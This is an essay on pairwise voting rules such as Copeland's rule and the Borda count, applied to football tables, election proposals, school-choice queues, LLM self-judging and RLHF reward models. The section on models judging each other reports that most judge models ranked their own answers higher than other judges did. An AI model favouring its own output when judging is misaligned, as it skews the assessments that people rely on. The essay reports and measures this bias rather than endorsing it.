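Most people have met something like Copeland's rule in sport. In its first season, 1888–89, the English Football League gave two points for a win and one for a draw, double the usual Copeland scores. Its organizers had considered counting only wins. Chess tournaments had already adopted one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

Most football leagues now give three points for a win, so a draw is worth a third of a win instead of half. A team with two wins and two losses is now level with one that has one win and three draws, instead of ranking behind it.

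Goal margins usually matter only when teams finish level on points. A 4–1 win adds three to a team's goal difference and a 3–2 win adds one. Fencing competitions break ties in the same way, using touches scored and conceded, so a 5–0 win helps more than a 5–4 win. Goal difference adds up margins over the whole season, so using it to break ties is like breaking Copeland ties by Borda count. Some competitions first compare results in the matches between the tied teams.

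A chess game has no score beyond its result, so organizers need another tie-break. One common choice, the Sonneborn–Berger score, adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with. This is almost the same as second-order Copeland.

Keeping goals out of the main count limits how much a team can gain by running up the score against a weak opponent. The Borda count rewards a similar kind of lopsided win in the 51–49 example, where B gains from beating C 100–0.

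A single match is a much weaker signal than a majority of many voters, which limits the comparison between sport and elections. If A has a 60 percent chance of beating B in any match and draws are impossible, B will still win 40 percent of the time. If 60 percent of a large population prefers A to B and a pollster asks 101 people at random, B will win a majority only about 2 percent of the time.

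The difference grows over a whole tournament. A team with a 60 percent chance of winning each of nine matches would win all nine in about one season in a hundred, but a candidate whom 60 percent of the population prefers to each of nine rivals would beat them all in practically every random sample of a thousand voters.

This also affects how well a league table shows which team is better. In *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries*, Edward Foley, an election-law scholar at Ohio State University, compares voting with college football. He considers it clear that a team with eight wins and one loss comes first if the next best has seven wins and two losses. That one-win lead decides the standings, but it is weak evidence that the first team is better. If every match were a coin toss, two teams would finish a nine-match season with different records more than 80 percent of the time.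 The scores can therefore add useful information in sport, even though each match has a clear winner.

### Proposals for public elections

Foley proposes a primary that works like a football season. Voters rank all the candidates, and the two with the best pairwise win–loss records advance to the general election in November. In one of his examples, a Populist is the first choice of 31 percent of voters, a Progressive of 25 percent, a Conservative of 24 percent and a Liberal of 20 percent. California's system, which advances the two candidates with the most votes, would send the Populist and the Progressive to the general election. The pairwise count advances the Conservative, who beats everyone, and the Liberal, who beats the Populist and the Progressive.

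Foley uses total margins to separate candidates with equal records. He illustrates this by adding a fifth candidate, an Opportunist, and adjusting the ballots. The Conservative still wins every contest and the Progressive loses every contest, while the other three have two wins each. They also form a cycle: the Liberal beats the Populist, the Populist beats the Opportunist, and the Opportunist beats the Liberal. The choice of tie-break decides who gets the second place in the final:

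| Candidate | Total margin, all contests | Total margin, tied candidates only | Smallest defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | **+20** | −10 | 12 |
| Opportunist | +8 | **+8** | 4 |
| Populist | +2 | +2 | **2** |

The figures are percentage points, and bold marks the winner under each tie-break. Foley's method advances the Liberal, who gained 50 points by beating the Progressive 75 to 25. Everyone else also beat the Progressive, but by smaller margins. Without that contest, the Liberal would have the worst total of the three. Total margin here mostly measures how badly the Progressive did against one opponent, although Foley regards it as a fair measure of how much the electorate favors a candidate.

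A newer proposal, Consensus Choice Voting, elects the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaks ties by the smallest loss instead. The campaign group Better Choices for Democracy promotes it with this rule, which Holliday analyzed.

Holliday wanted a method that voters and policymakers could easily understand, because other ways of resolving cycles have given pairwise voting a reputation for complexity. The tie-break should rarely be needed, because nearly all American ranked-choice elections have had a Condorcet winner. If the smallest losses are also equal, Holliday suggests comparing the tied candidates' second-smallest losses, and so on, before drawing lots.

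Foley makes the political case for the idea in Social Impact Review's *How Consensus Choice Voting Could Strengthen U.S. Democracy*. Suppose 40 percent of voters like Blue best and Red least, and 35 percent like Red best and Blue least. The other 25 percent like Purple best, and four-fifths of them prefer Red to Blue. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Purple first, and Red then beats Blue by 55 to 45. But Purple would beat Blue by 60 to 40 and Red by 65 to 35, so Consensus Choice elects Purple.

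He argues that American primaries often remove candidates like Purple before the general election. By his count, 25 Republican senators won their seats after defeating a primary opponent whom most general-election voters would have preferred. General-election voters never got to choose between those pairs of candidates, so the figure depends on his judgment of how they would have voted.

This version reverses the order of his football-style plan. The pairwise count comes in the general election, after a primary open to all parties has chosen the three to five candidates with the most votes. A candidate whom many people rank second could therefore still be eliminated in the primary. Advancing five candidates instead of three would reduce that risk, but voters would have more names to rank. Consensus Choice remains a proposal, so there are no results yet to show how parties and voters would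 adapt to it.

### Turning priority lists into one queue

Pairwise rules can also combine official priority lists. A school district might use a serial dictatorship, in which students take turns choosing their favorite remaining place. Students have no reason to lie about what they want, but someone has to decide the order, and each school may have its own legal priorities. If one student takes a place that another student wanted and had higher priority for, the second student has justified envy.

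Hamdan (2026), in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, studied how to order the students so as to keep such cases to a minimum. The order can depend on the schools' priorities but not on the students' stated preferences, because otherwise students could lie to get an earlier turn. One example has five students and five schools with one place each:

- School a: 1 > 4 > 3 > 2 > 5
- School b: 5 > 1 > 3 > 4 > 2
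- School c: 2 > 3 > 4 > 1 > 5
- School d: 2 > 3 > 1 > 4 > 5
- School e: 4 > 2 > 1 > 5 > 3

Here the schools are the voters and the students are the candidates. Hamdan breaks ties in favor of the lower number, and three rules then give three different orders:

| Rule | Scores of students 1 to 5 | Order | Expected cases of justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.8 |
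| Borda | 12, 12, 10, 11, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 4.0 |
| Kemeny | – | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 |

The last column applies when all the students have the same preferences and every ranking of the schools is equally likely. Each student then envies everyone who chose earlier. If student 1 chooses before student 2, the envy is justified when the school that student 1 takes gives student 2 priority. Student 1 is equally likely to take any of the five schools, and three of them give student 2 priority, so this pair adds three-fifths of a case on average. The total for all ten pairs is the number of times the order contradicts a school's list, divided by five. Kemeny's rule minimizes those contradictions, so under these assumptions its order always minimizes the average number of cases of justified envy, as Hamdan proved.

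Much of the disagreement in this example comes from the tie-break. Copeland's rule ties student 1 with 2 and student 3 with 4. Three of the five schools put 2 above 1, and three put 3 above 4. Breaking each tie in favor of the student most schools prefer would therefore give Kemeny's order. The Borda count would still put 4 ahead of 3.

Margins have a concrete meaning here, since each school on the losing side of a pairwise contest could give rise to justified envy. The best way to count them depends on the assumptions. If students have different preferences, someone near the end of the queue is more likely to envy the first student than to envy the student just ahead. If schools have several places each, the second student to choose can't envy the first. Hamdan showed that the best order in these cases comes from versions of Kemeny's rule that weight some disagreements more than others.

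### Ranking AI models

Researchers can rank AI systems in the same way, treating each test or judge as a voter and each system as a candidate. This avoids adding up scores measured in different units, but it discards the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose model A scores 81, 71 and 61 on three tests, and model B scores 80, 70 and 90. B has the higher average, 80 to 71, but Copeland's rule and the Borda count both choose A, because A wins two of the three tests and B's 29-point lead on the third counts as only one win.

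Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tested six language models from 2024: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each model answered every question, then ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. A voting rule combined the six rankings for each question. Gao and colleagues compared the result with the models' order on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of AI answers.

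They measured agreement with two standard correlations, both of which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, while Pearson's also takes account of how far apart the positions are. These are the averages over a set of general questions written by GPT-4:

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
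| Kemeny's rule | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Copeland's rule | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson's rule | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda count | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| Instant-runoff voting | −0.151 | −0.237 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |

Dodgson's rule ranks candidates by how few swaps of neighbors on the ballots would make each one the Condorcet winner. It did best on one measure, and Kemeny's rule did best on the other. Copeland's rule did better than the Borda count on Pearson's measure but worse on Kendall's. These results were reversed on a set of school-level math problems, where the Borda count led by 0.670 to 0.665 on Pearson's measure and Copeland's rule led by 0.568 to 0.563 on Kendall's.

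These differences are too small to show which of the two is better. The Borda count and average rank always give the same order when every judge ranks every answer, yet their Kendall correlations in the table differ by 0.026, the same gap as between the Borda count and Copeland's rule. Incomplete rankings or the treatment of ties could explain this, and could also affect the other comparisons. Ties are especially common under Copeland's rule because six judges can easily split 3–3.

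The judges may have been right despite the low correlations, because Chatbot Arena gives one ranking for a whole subject, and a model that is weak overall can still give the best answer to a particular question. When Gao and colleagues averaged the Kemeny rankings over all the questions in a test, the Pearson correlation with the human ranking rose to 0.941 for the math problems and 0.914 for creative writing. Ranking the models by their accuracy on the math problems gave only 0.319. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy did slightly better than the judges, by 0.932 to 0.919. Gao and colleagues reported these overall correlations only for Kemeny's rule, so we can't tell from them whether Copeland's rule would have done as well.

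Most of the judges favored their own answers. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.02, while the other five models gave it 3.93. Combining the rankings removed most of this advantage. Under Kemeny's rule, Haiku's average position was 3.98 with self-rankings and 4.02 without them. GPT-4o's November version gained more, moving from 2.71 to 2.40 when self-rankings counted, so leaving them out is still safer.

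## Combining human judgements to train AI models

Developers also have to choose between counting wins and adding up votes when they train a language model on people's opinions of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators act as the voters and the model's answers as the candidates. The annotators compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that fits those choices, then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

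Annotators often disagree, but the reward model can give each answer only one score, so the method used to fit it works as a voting rule, even if nobody intended it to. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual approach treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. That is reasonable when one answer contains a factual mistake, but less so when people differ about how blunt or cautious a model should be.

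### Fitting scores to comparisons

The standard method uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that if answers X and Y have scores *r*(X) and *r*(Y), an annotator prefers X with probability:

σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 percent. Alipour and Goyal used the same logistic curve for noisy votes, but they gave each voter separate utilities, while a reward model uses one set of scores for everybody.

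Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely. Every time someone prefers X to Y, the following amount goes into a total called the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

−ln σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y))

This is 0.69 if the two scores are level, 0.13 if X leads by 2 and 2.13 if X trails by 2.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the reward model can give each answer any score, and annotators judge every pair equally often. Raising *r*(X) reduces the loss from comparisons that X won and increases the loss from those it lost. At the lowest point the two effects cancel out, which happens when the model predicts exactly as many wins for X as it actually had:

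sum over opponents Y of (share of annotators who prefer X to Y) = sum over opponents Y of σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y))

The left side is X's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. Adding ½ to both sides, as if X had tied a contest with itself, turns the right side into *F*(*r*(X)), where *F*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(Y)) over all the answers, including X. *F* is the same for every answer and increases with *t*, so one answer has a higher score *r* than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

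In the 51–49 example, where 51 voters rank A > B > C and 49 rank B > C > A, the fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. The model predicts that 67 percent of people prefer B to A, although only 49 percent do. It makes this error because one set of scores can't match all three contests, and B's 100–0 win over C raises B's score.

The result depends on annotators judging all pairs equally often. If they compared A with B at least 25 times as often as they compared either one with C, the fit would put A first. Developers can therefore change the winner by choosing which pairs to show people, even if nobody's preferences change.

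The size of a lead also matters when developers adjust the language model. The standard method rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*s* × score), where *s* is the strength of the adjustment, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. B's lead of 0.71 multiplies its probability relative to A by about 2 when *s* is 1 and by about 35 when *s* is 5.

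### Majority-vote labels

This method becomes Copeland's rule when several annotators judge each pair and developers replace their judgements with one majority-vote label. A 51–49 split and a 100–0 split then both produce the same label, "better" for the winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) considered this case in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*.

The proof is the same as before, except that the left side of the equation is now the number of pairwise contests X wins. The fitted scores therefore rank the answers by Copeland score. Every pair must carry the same total weight, so a tied vote should count as half a label in each direction.

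In the 51–49 example, the labels put A above B and C, and B above C. The fitted scores follow that order but never converge, because moving them further apart always reduces the loss. Adding a small penalty for large scores makes them converge without changing the order.

Majority-vote labels also don't record how close each contest was. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer the first of two answers. Fitting the individual judgements gives that answer a lead of 0.41. At *s* = 1, a model that started out producing the two equally often would then produce them 60 and 40 percent of the time. Fitting the majority-vote label instead increases the lead until something else stops it, so the model may almost never give the answer that 40 percent of annotators prefer. Xiao and colleagues themselves argue that producing only the majority's favorite is unfair to the minority.

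It is hard to establish which datasets use majority-vote labels. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects take majority votes and discard the rest of the information as noise. The papers they cite include OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing text and Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method that guides training with written principles. Xiao and colleagues say only that some studies assume developers use majority-vote labels, citing the papers on two public datasets, HelpSteer and OpenAssistant. This is weak evidence that anyone is training on Copeland scores, which would require a majority-vote label for every pair of answers to a prompt. When there are only two answers, Copeland's rule and the Borda count give the same ranking.

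### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice despite its connection to the Borda count, which can reject a Condorcet winner. Annotation is expensive, so developers usually collect only one judgement per pair. The majority-vote label is then the same as the individual label, so the ordinary fit already ranks answers by Copeland score. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this fit will find the Condorcet winner if there is one.

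This is true of the Condorcet winner among the labels, but the labels may have a different winner from the population. Suppose a different random person from the 51–49 population judges each pair. B always beats C, but the other two contests are almost coin tosses. The possible results are:

- B wins both its contests: 49 percent
- A wins both its contests: 26 percent
- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 25 percent

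A is the Condorcet winner in the population, but B is nearly twice as likely as A to be the Condorcet winner among the labels. If one person judges all three pairs, A comes first 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent. Having one person judge every pair is closer to OpenAI's method in a 2022 project that Xiao and colleagues quote, where each annotator ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. If only one person ranks the answers to a prompt, the fit returns that person's ranking.

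More prompts don't solve the problem. With one random judgement per pair, an answer's expected number of wins is the sum of its vote shares, which is its Borda score divided by the number of voters. The expected number is 1.02 for A, 1.49 for B and 0.49 for C. Suppose the same three kinds of answer come up in thousands of prompts, and the reward model must give each kind one score. Training adds up the losses from all the prompts, so the fitted model ranks the three kinds by their average number of wins and puts B first, as Borda does.

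Xiao and colleagues rely only partly on the single-label argument. They describe the consistency they found as "largely incidental", a result of the cost of labelling, and suggest that developers who can afford several annotators per pair use majority votes.

### How many annotators each pair needs

In the 51–49 example, suppose *k* random people judge each pair, with *k* odd to avoid ties, and the majority decides the label. Let *q* be the probability that A wins such a vote against B, which is also its probability of winning against C. A's expected number of wins is 2*q*. B always beats C and beats A with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected number of wins is 2 − *q*. A therefore has more expected wins than B only when *k* is large enough to make *q* more than two-thirds.

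| Annotators per pair | Chance that A wins each vote | Expected wins for A | Expected wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| 11 | 53% | 1.05 | 1.47 |
| 101 | 58% | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| About 460 | 67% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1,001 | 74% | 1.47 | 1.26 |
| 10,001 | 98% | 1.95 | 1.02 |

As *k* grows, a majority vote among *k* annotators therefore moves the fit gradually from the Borda count (at *k* = 1) to Copeland's rule. With 101 annotators per pair, the fit would still rank these answers in the Borda order.

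A clearer majority takes far fewer people to detect. If 60 percent of the population ranked A > B > C and 40 percent ranked B > C > A, the Borda count would still elect B, but five annotators per pair would be enough to put A ahead. In the 51–49 case, paying 460 people to judge one pair would be hard to justify, since the same budget could buy one judgement on each of 460 pairs.

### When the reward model can't produce every ranking

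So far, each answer's score could be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it calculates scores from an answer's features. In the simplest version, the features are numbers that a language model produces for each answer. The reward is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can give B a higher score than C even when every annotator prefers C to B.

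That seems strange, because each annotator in their model also has linear preferences, so there are always weights that respect the unanimous choice. A small example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how it can happen. Suppose answers have two features, detail and warmth, that every annotator values an answer at half its detail plus its warmth, and that the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1.

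| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to every annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The best fit puts a weight of almost 1 on detail and only 0.06 on warmth. A has much more detail than B or C and appears in two of the three comparisons, so a large weight on detail makes the model more confident about those two. B and C are so similar that putting them in the wrong order only raises that pair's loss to 0.74, from the 0.69 it would be if their scores were equal.

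Even without an explicit limit on the weights, disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some people prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two scores greatly increases the loss on one group's comparisons. Minimising the loss therefore keeps the weights small and favours the features that reduce it most. A feature that decides a unanimous but minor comparison can then get too little weight.

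A linear reward with thousands of features can usually produce any ranking of a few answers to one prompt. The restriction to linear rewards matters because the same weights have to work for every prompt.

Majority-vote labels don't fix this. Ge and colleagues showed that fitting a linear reward to these labels returns the majority's ranking if the majorities form a complete ranking and some set of weights can produce it. But they proved that every linear rule that uses only which option beat which will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. The features can make it impossible for a linear reward to follow every majority. A rule that ignores margins can't distinguish a unanimous majority from a 51–49 one, so it may overrule the unanimous one instead.

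Ordinary Copeland voting doesn't have this problem. If everyone prefers X to Y, X beats Y and everything Y beats, so X has a higher Copeland score. The problem arises only when the reward model can't produce the Copeland ranking.

### Building a ranking one place at a time

Ge and colleagues proposed a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality here means respecting every unanimous preference. The rule works as follows:

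1. Calculate each answer's Copeland score, and list every pair on which all the annotators agree.
2. Find the answers that could come first under some set of weights that respects every pair on the list. Put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
3. Keep that answer in first place, and find the answers that could come second under the same conditions. Put the one with the highest Copeland score second.
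4. Continue until every answer has a place.

The procedure can't get stuck at the start, because any annotator's own weights respect all the unanimous preferences. Each later step keeps at least one complete ranking possible.

An example with three annotators shows why the check on weights is necessary. There are four answers, and each of D's features is the average of the other three answers' features. The annotators rank them as follows:

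- Annotator 1: A > D > B > C
- Annotator 2: B > D > C > A
- Annotator 3: C > D > A > B

D beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner. But its score under a linear reward is always the average of the other three scores, so it can never come first. A, B and C have one win each, and breaking ties alphabetically puts A first. D has the most wins and can come second, so the final ranking is A, D, B, C. The rule gets as close to the Copeland ranking as the features allow, but D, a compromise answer that two-thirds of annotators prefer to each alternative, still doesn't win.

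Ge and colleagues proved that the rule respects unanimous preferences and follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a ranking that some set of weights can produce. It always ranks a majority's first choice at the top, and moving the winner up someone's ranking can't make it lose. Like Copeland's rule, it can give a different ranking when two groups that each produced the same ranking combine their votes.

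Checking whether an answer can take a place means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Ten answers need at most 55 of these checks, but a thousand need about 500,000. The list could be long because the weights have to work across prompts, so it may include answers to many of them.

Getting the data may be harder than doing the computation. The rule requires knowing which option the majority prefers in every pair and which of those preferences are unanimous, but a typical annotator judges only a few pairs. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from a sample or predicting each person's full ranking from their answers. Either approach could miss a dissenter and wrongly treat a preference as unanimous. Their work on the rule is theoretical, and they don't test whether it trains a better model.

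### Keeping the loss and changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a solution that would fit existing training methods more easily. They first tried more flexible reward models, but a polynomial reward of any fixed degree can still go against unanimous preferences. For degree 2, their example needs only eight answers and three voters. A neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two can also fail in this way, if its parameters have a suitable limit. They suspect that larger networks have the same problem, but haven't proved it.

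The positive result comes from changing the comparisons instead. The difference between two answers' features has a direction, which determines who prefers which answer, and a length, which affects how much the pair contributes to the loss. If every direction is equally common, every difference has the same length, and the voters have at least two different sets of preferences, then the best-fitting linear reward respects all unanimous preferences, including those between answers that nobody compared.

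The proof uses the symmetry of the data. When the comparisons cover all directions evenly, each voter's loss depends only on the size of the reward's weights and how closely their direction matches that of the voter's own weights. If the fitted weights went against a unanimous preference, turning them toward it without changing their size could align them more closely with every voter's weights. That would lower every voter's loss, so the original weights couldn't have been the best fit.

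Both conditions are idealized. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy found that unanimity can fail even when the directions are covered evenly, if the lengths vary with direction.

Their method doesn't turn the fit into Copeland's rule, because even with ideal data it can contradict a complete ranking supported by majorities. They question whether this is a fault. If two groups want different things and one grows from 49 to 51 percent of the voters, following majorities means switching completely from one set of weights to the other, while a compromise might suit both groups better. This is another form of the objection that Copeland's rule lacks continuity.

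How much unanimity matters depends on who the voters are. A large group of annotators will rarely all agree on which of two answers is better. But Hollender and Kraiczy also consider treating principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, as in Constitutional AI. With only two or three principles, unanimous preferences should be common, and reversing a unanimous preference would mean rewarding an answer that was both less helpful and more harmful.

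### A smooth loss for counting wins

Majority-vote labels require several people to judge each pair. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, tried to get Copeland's rule from individual comparisons by changing the loss. Let Δ be *r*(X) − *r*(Y), and let *y* be 1 if the annotator prefers X and −1 if they prefer Y. Their Soft Copeland loss for one comparison is:

−*y* × tanh(*β*(σ(Δ/*τ*) − ½)) + (*λ*/2)Δ²

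The tanh function turns the difference in scores into a number between −1 and 1, a soft version of a loss or a win. It changes quickly when the scores are close and levels off when they are far apart, so widening an already large lead brings little benefit. A smaller *τ* or a larger *β* makes the change more abrupt, and the *λ* term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

An and colleagues tested the Soft Copeland loss on artificial preferences among five, seven and nine candidates, with a separate, freely adjustable score for each candidate. The sets of preferences included consistent ones, near-ties and cycles. Soft Copeland reliably picked the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority structure, but it was sensitive when contests were nearly even. The Bradley–Terry loss failed to recover the Copeland winner in the cyclic and near-tie cases. In another test, where the comparisons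 came from a mixture of groups with different preferences, Soft Copeland usually found the Condorcet winner and Bradley–Terry often missed it.

This doesn't establish that the new loss follows Copeland's rule. If the curve becomes a sudden step from −1 to 1 and the *λ* term is negligible, each comparison adds −1 to the loss when the scores agree with the annotator and 1 when they disagree. The Kemeny ranking, which contradicts the fewest individual preferences, then minimizes the loss. At the other extreme, a very large *τ* makes the curve almost a straight line, and the best scores are proportional to each candidate's total margin, which gives the Borda ranking.

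In Fishburn's nine-voter example, the Copeland winner is B, but the Kemeny and Borda winners are both A. The Soft Copeland loss would therefore rank A first at both extremes. This happens because the loss still counts each annotator's comparison separately, so a 100–0 contest has far more influence than a 51–49 one. Kemeny's rule and Copeland's both rank any Condorcet winner first, so checking that the loss does too can't show which of the two rules it matches.

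An and colleagues prove that, as the curve becomes a step, a candidate's average value on it becomes its wins minus its losses. But these wins and losses come from comparing the fitted scores, not from the annotators' votes, and the result would hold for any list of scores. They also prove that, for a single pair on its own, the loss favors the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss does too, yet it gives the Borda ranking when there are more than two candidates.

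The loss may still be useful as an adjustable compromise between Borda and Kemeny. An and colleagues haven't tested it on real annotations or used it to train a language model, and they acknowledge that sampling noise could affect the results. The curve also makes the loss non-convex, so training can end with scores that aren't the best available. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this problem when the scores can vary freely.

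### Near-duplicate answers

Clones are a bigger concern here than in most elections because a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same answer in slightly different words. The fitted scores follow the Borda count, so extra versions can change which of the other answers ranks highest.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer X to Y, 55 percent prefer X to Z, and 70 percent prefer Y to Z. X has the highest Borda score. If we add a near-copy of Z that ties with Z and gets the same results against X and Y, Y then has the highest score, because Y beats Z by more than X does and the results against Z now count twice.

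Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed a solution in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues describe. The method weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Near-copies split a region between them, so each has a smaller weight. The method then multiplies the loss from each comparison by the weights of both answers and adds a small penalty to keep the scores from growing too large.

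In the example, suppose X, Y and Z start with a third of the weight each, and the near-copy takes half of Z's share. The fit ranks answers by their average share of the vote, counting each answer as tied with itself:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three answers | 55.0% | 53.3% | 41.7% |
| With a near-copy of Z | 55.0% | 57.5% | 43.8% |
| With a near-copy of Z and weights | 55.0% | 53.3% | 41.7% |

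Majority-vote labels would also keep X first here, because X beats both of the others, but they don't protect against clones when there is a cycle.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that if a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the weighted method gives the two almost the same score and barely changes any other score. Developers therefore don't have to find and merge every near-duplicate. But the proof assumes that annotators' preferences change gradually as answers change, so it doesn't cover a very close copy that everyone ranks below the original, as they rank C below B in the 51–49 example. Such copies help the original most under the Borda count.

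The weights also depend on how developers measure the distance between answers. A measure based on wording might rate two sets of medical instructions as almost identical if they differ only in the dose, even though one is safe and the other dangerous. An answer that is far from all the others gets a large weight whether or not it is good, so comparisons with it have more influence on how the other answers rank.
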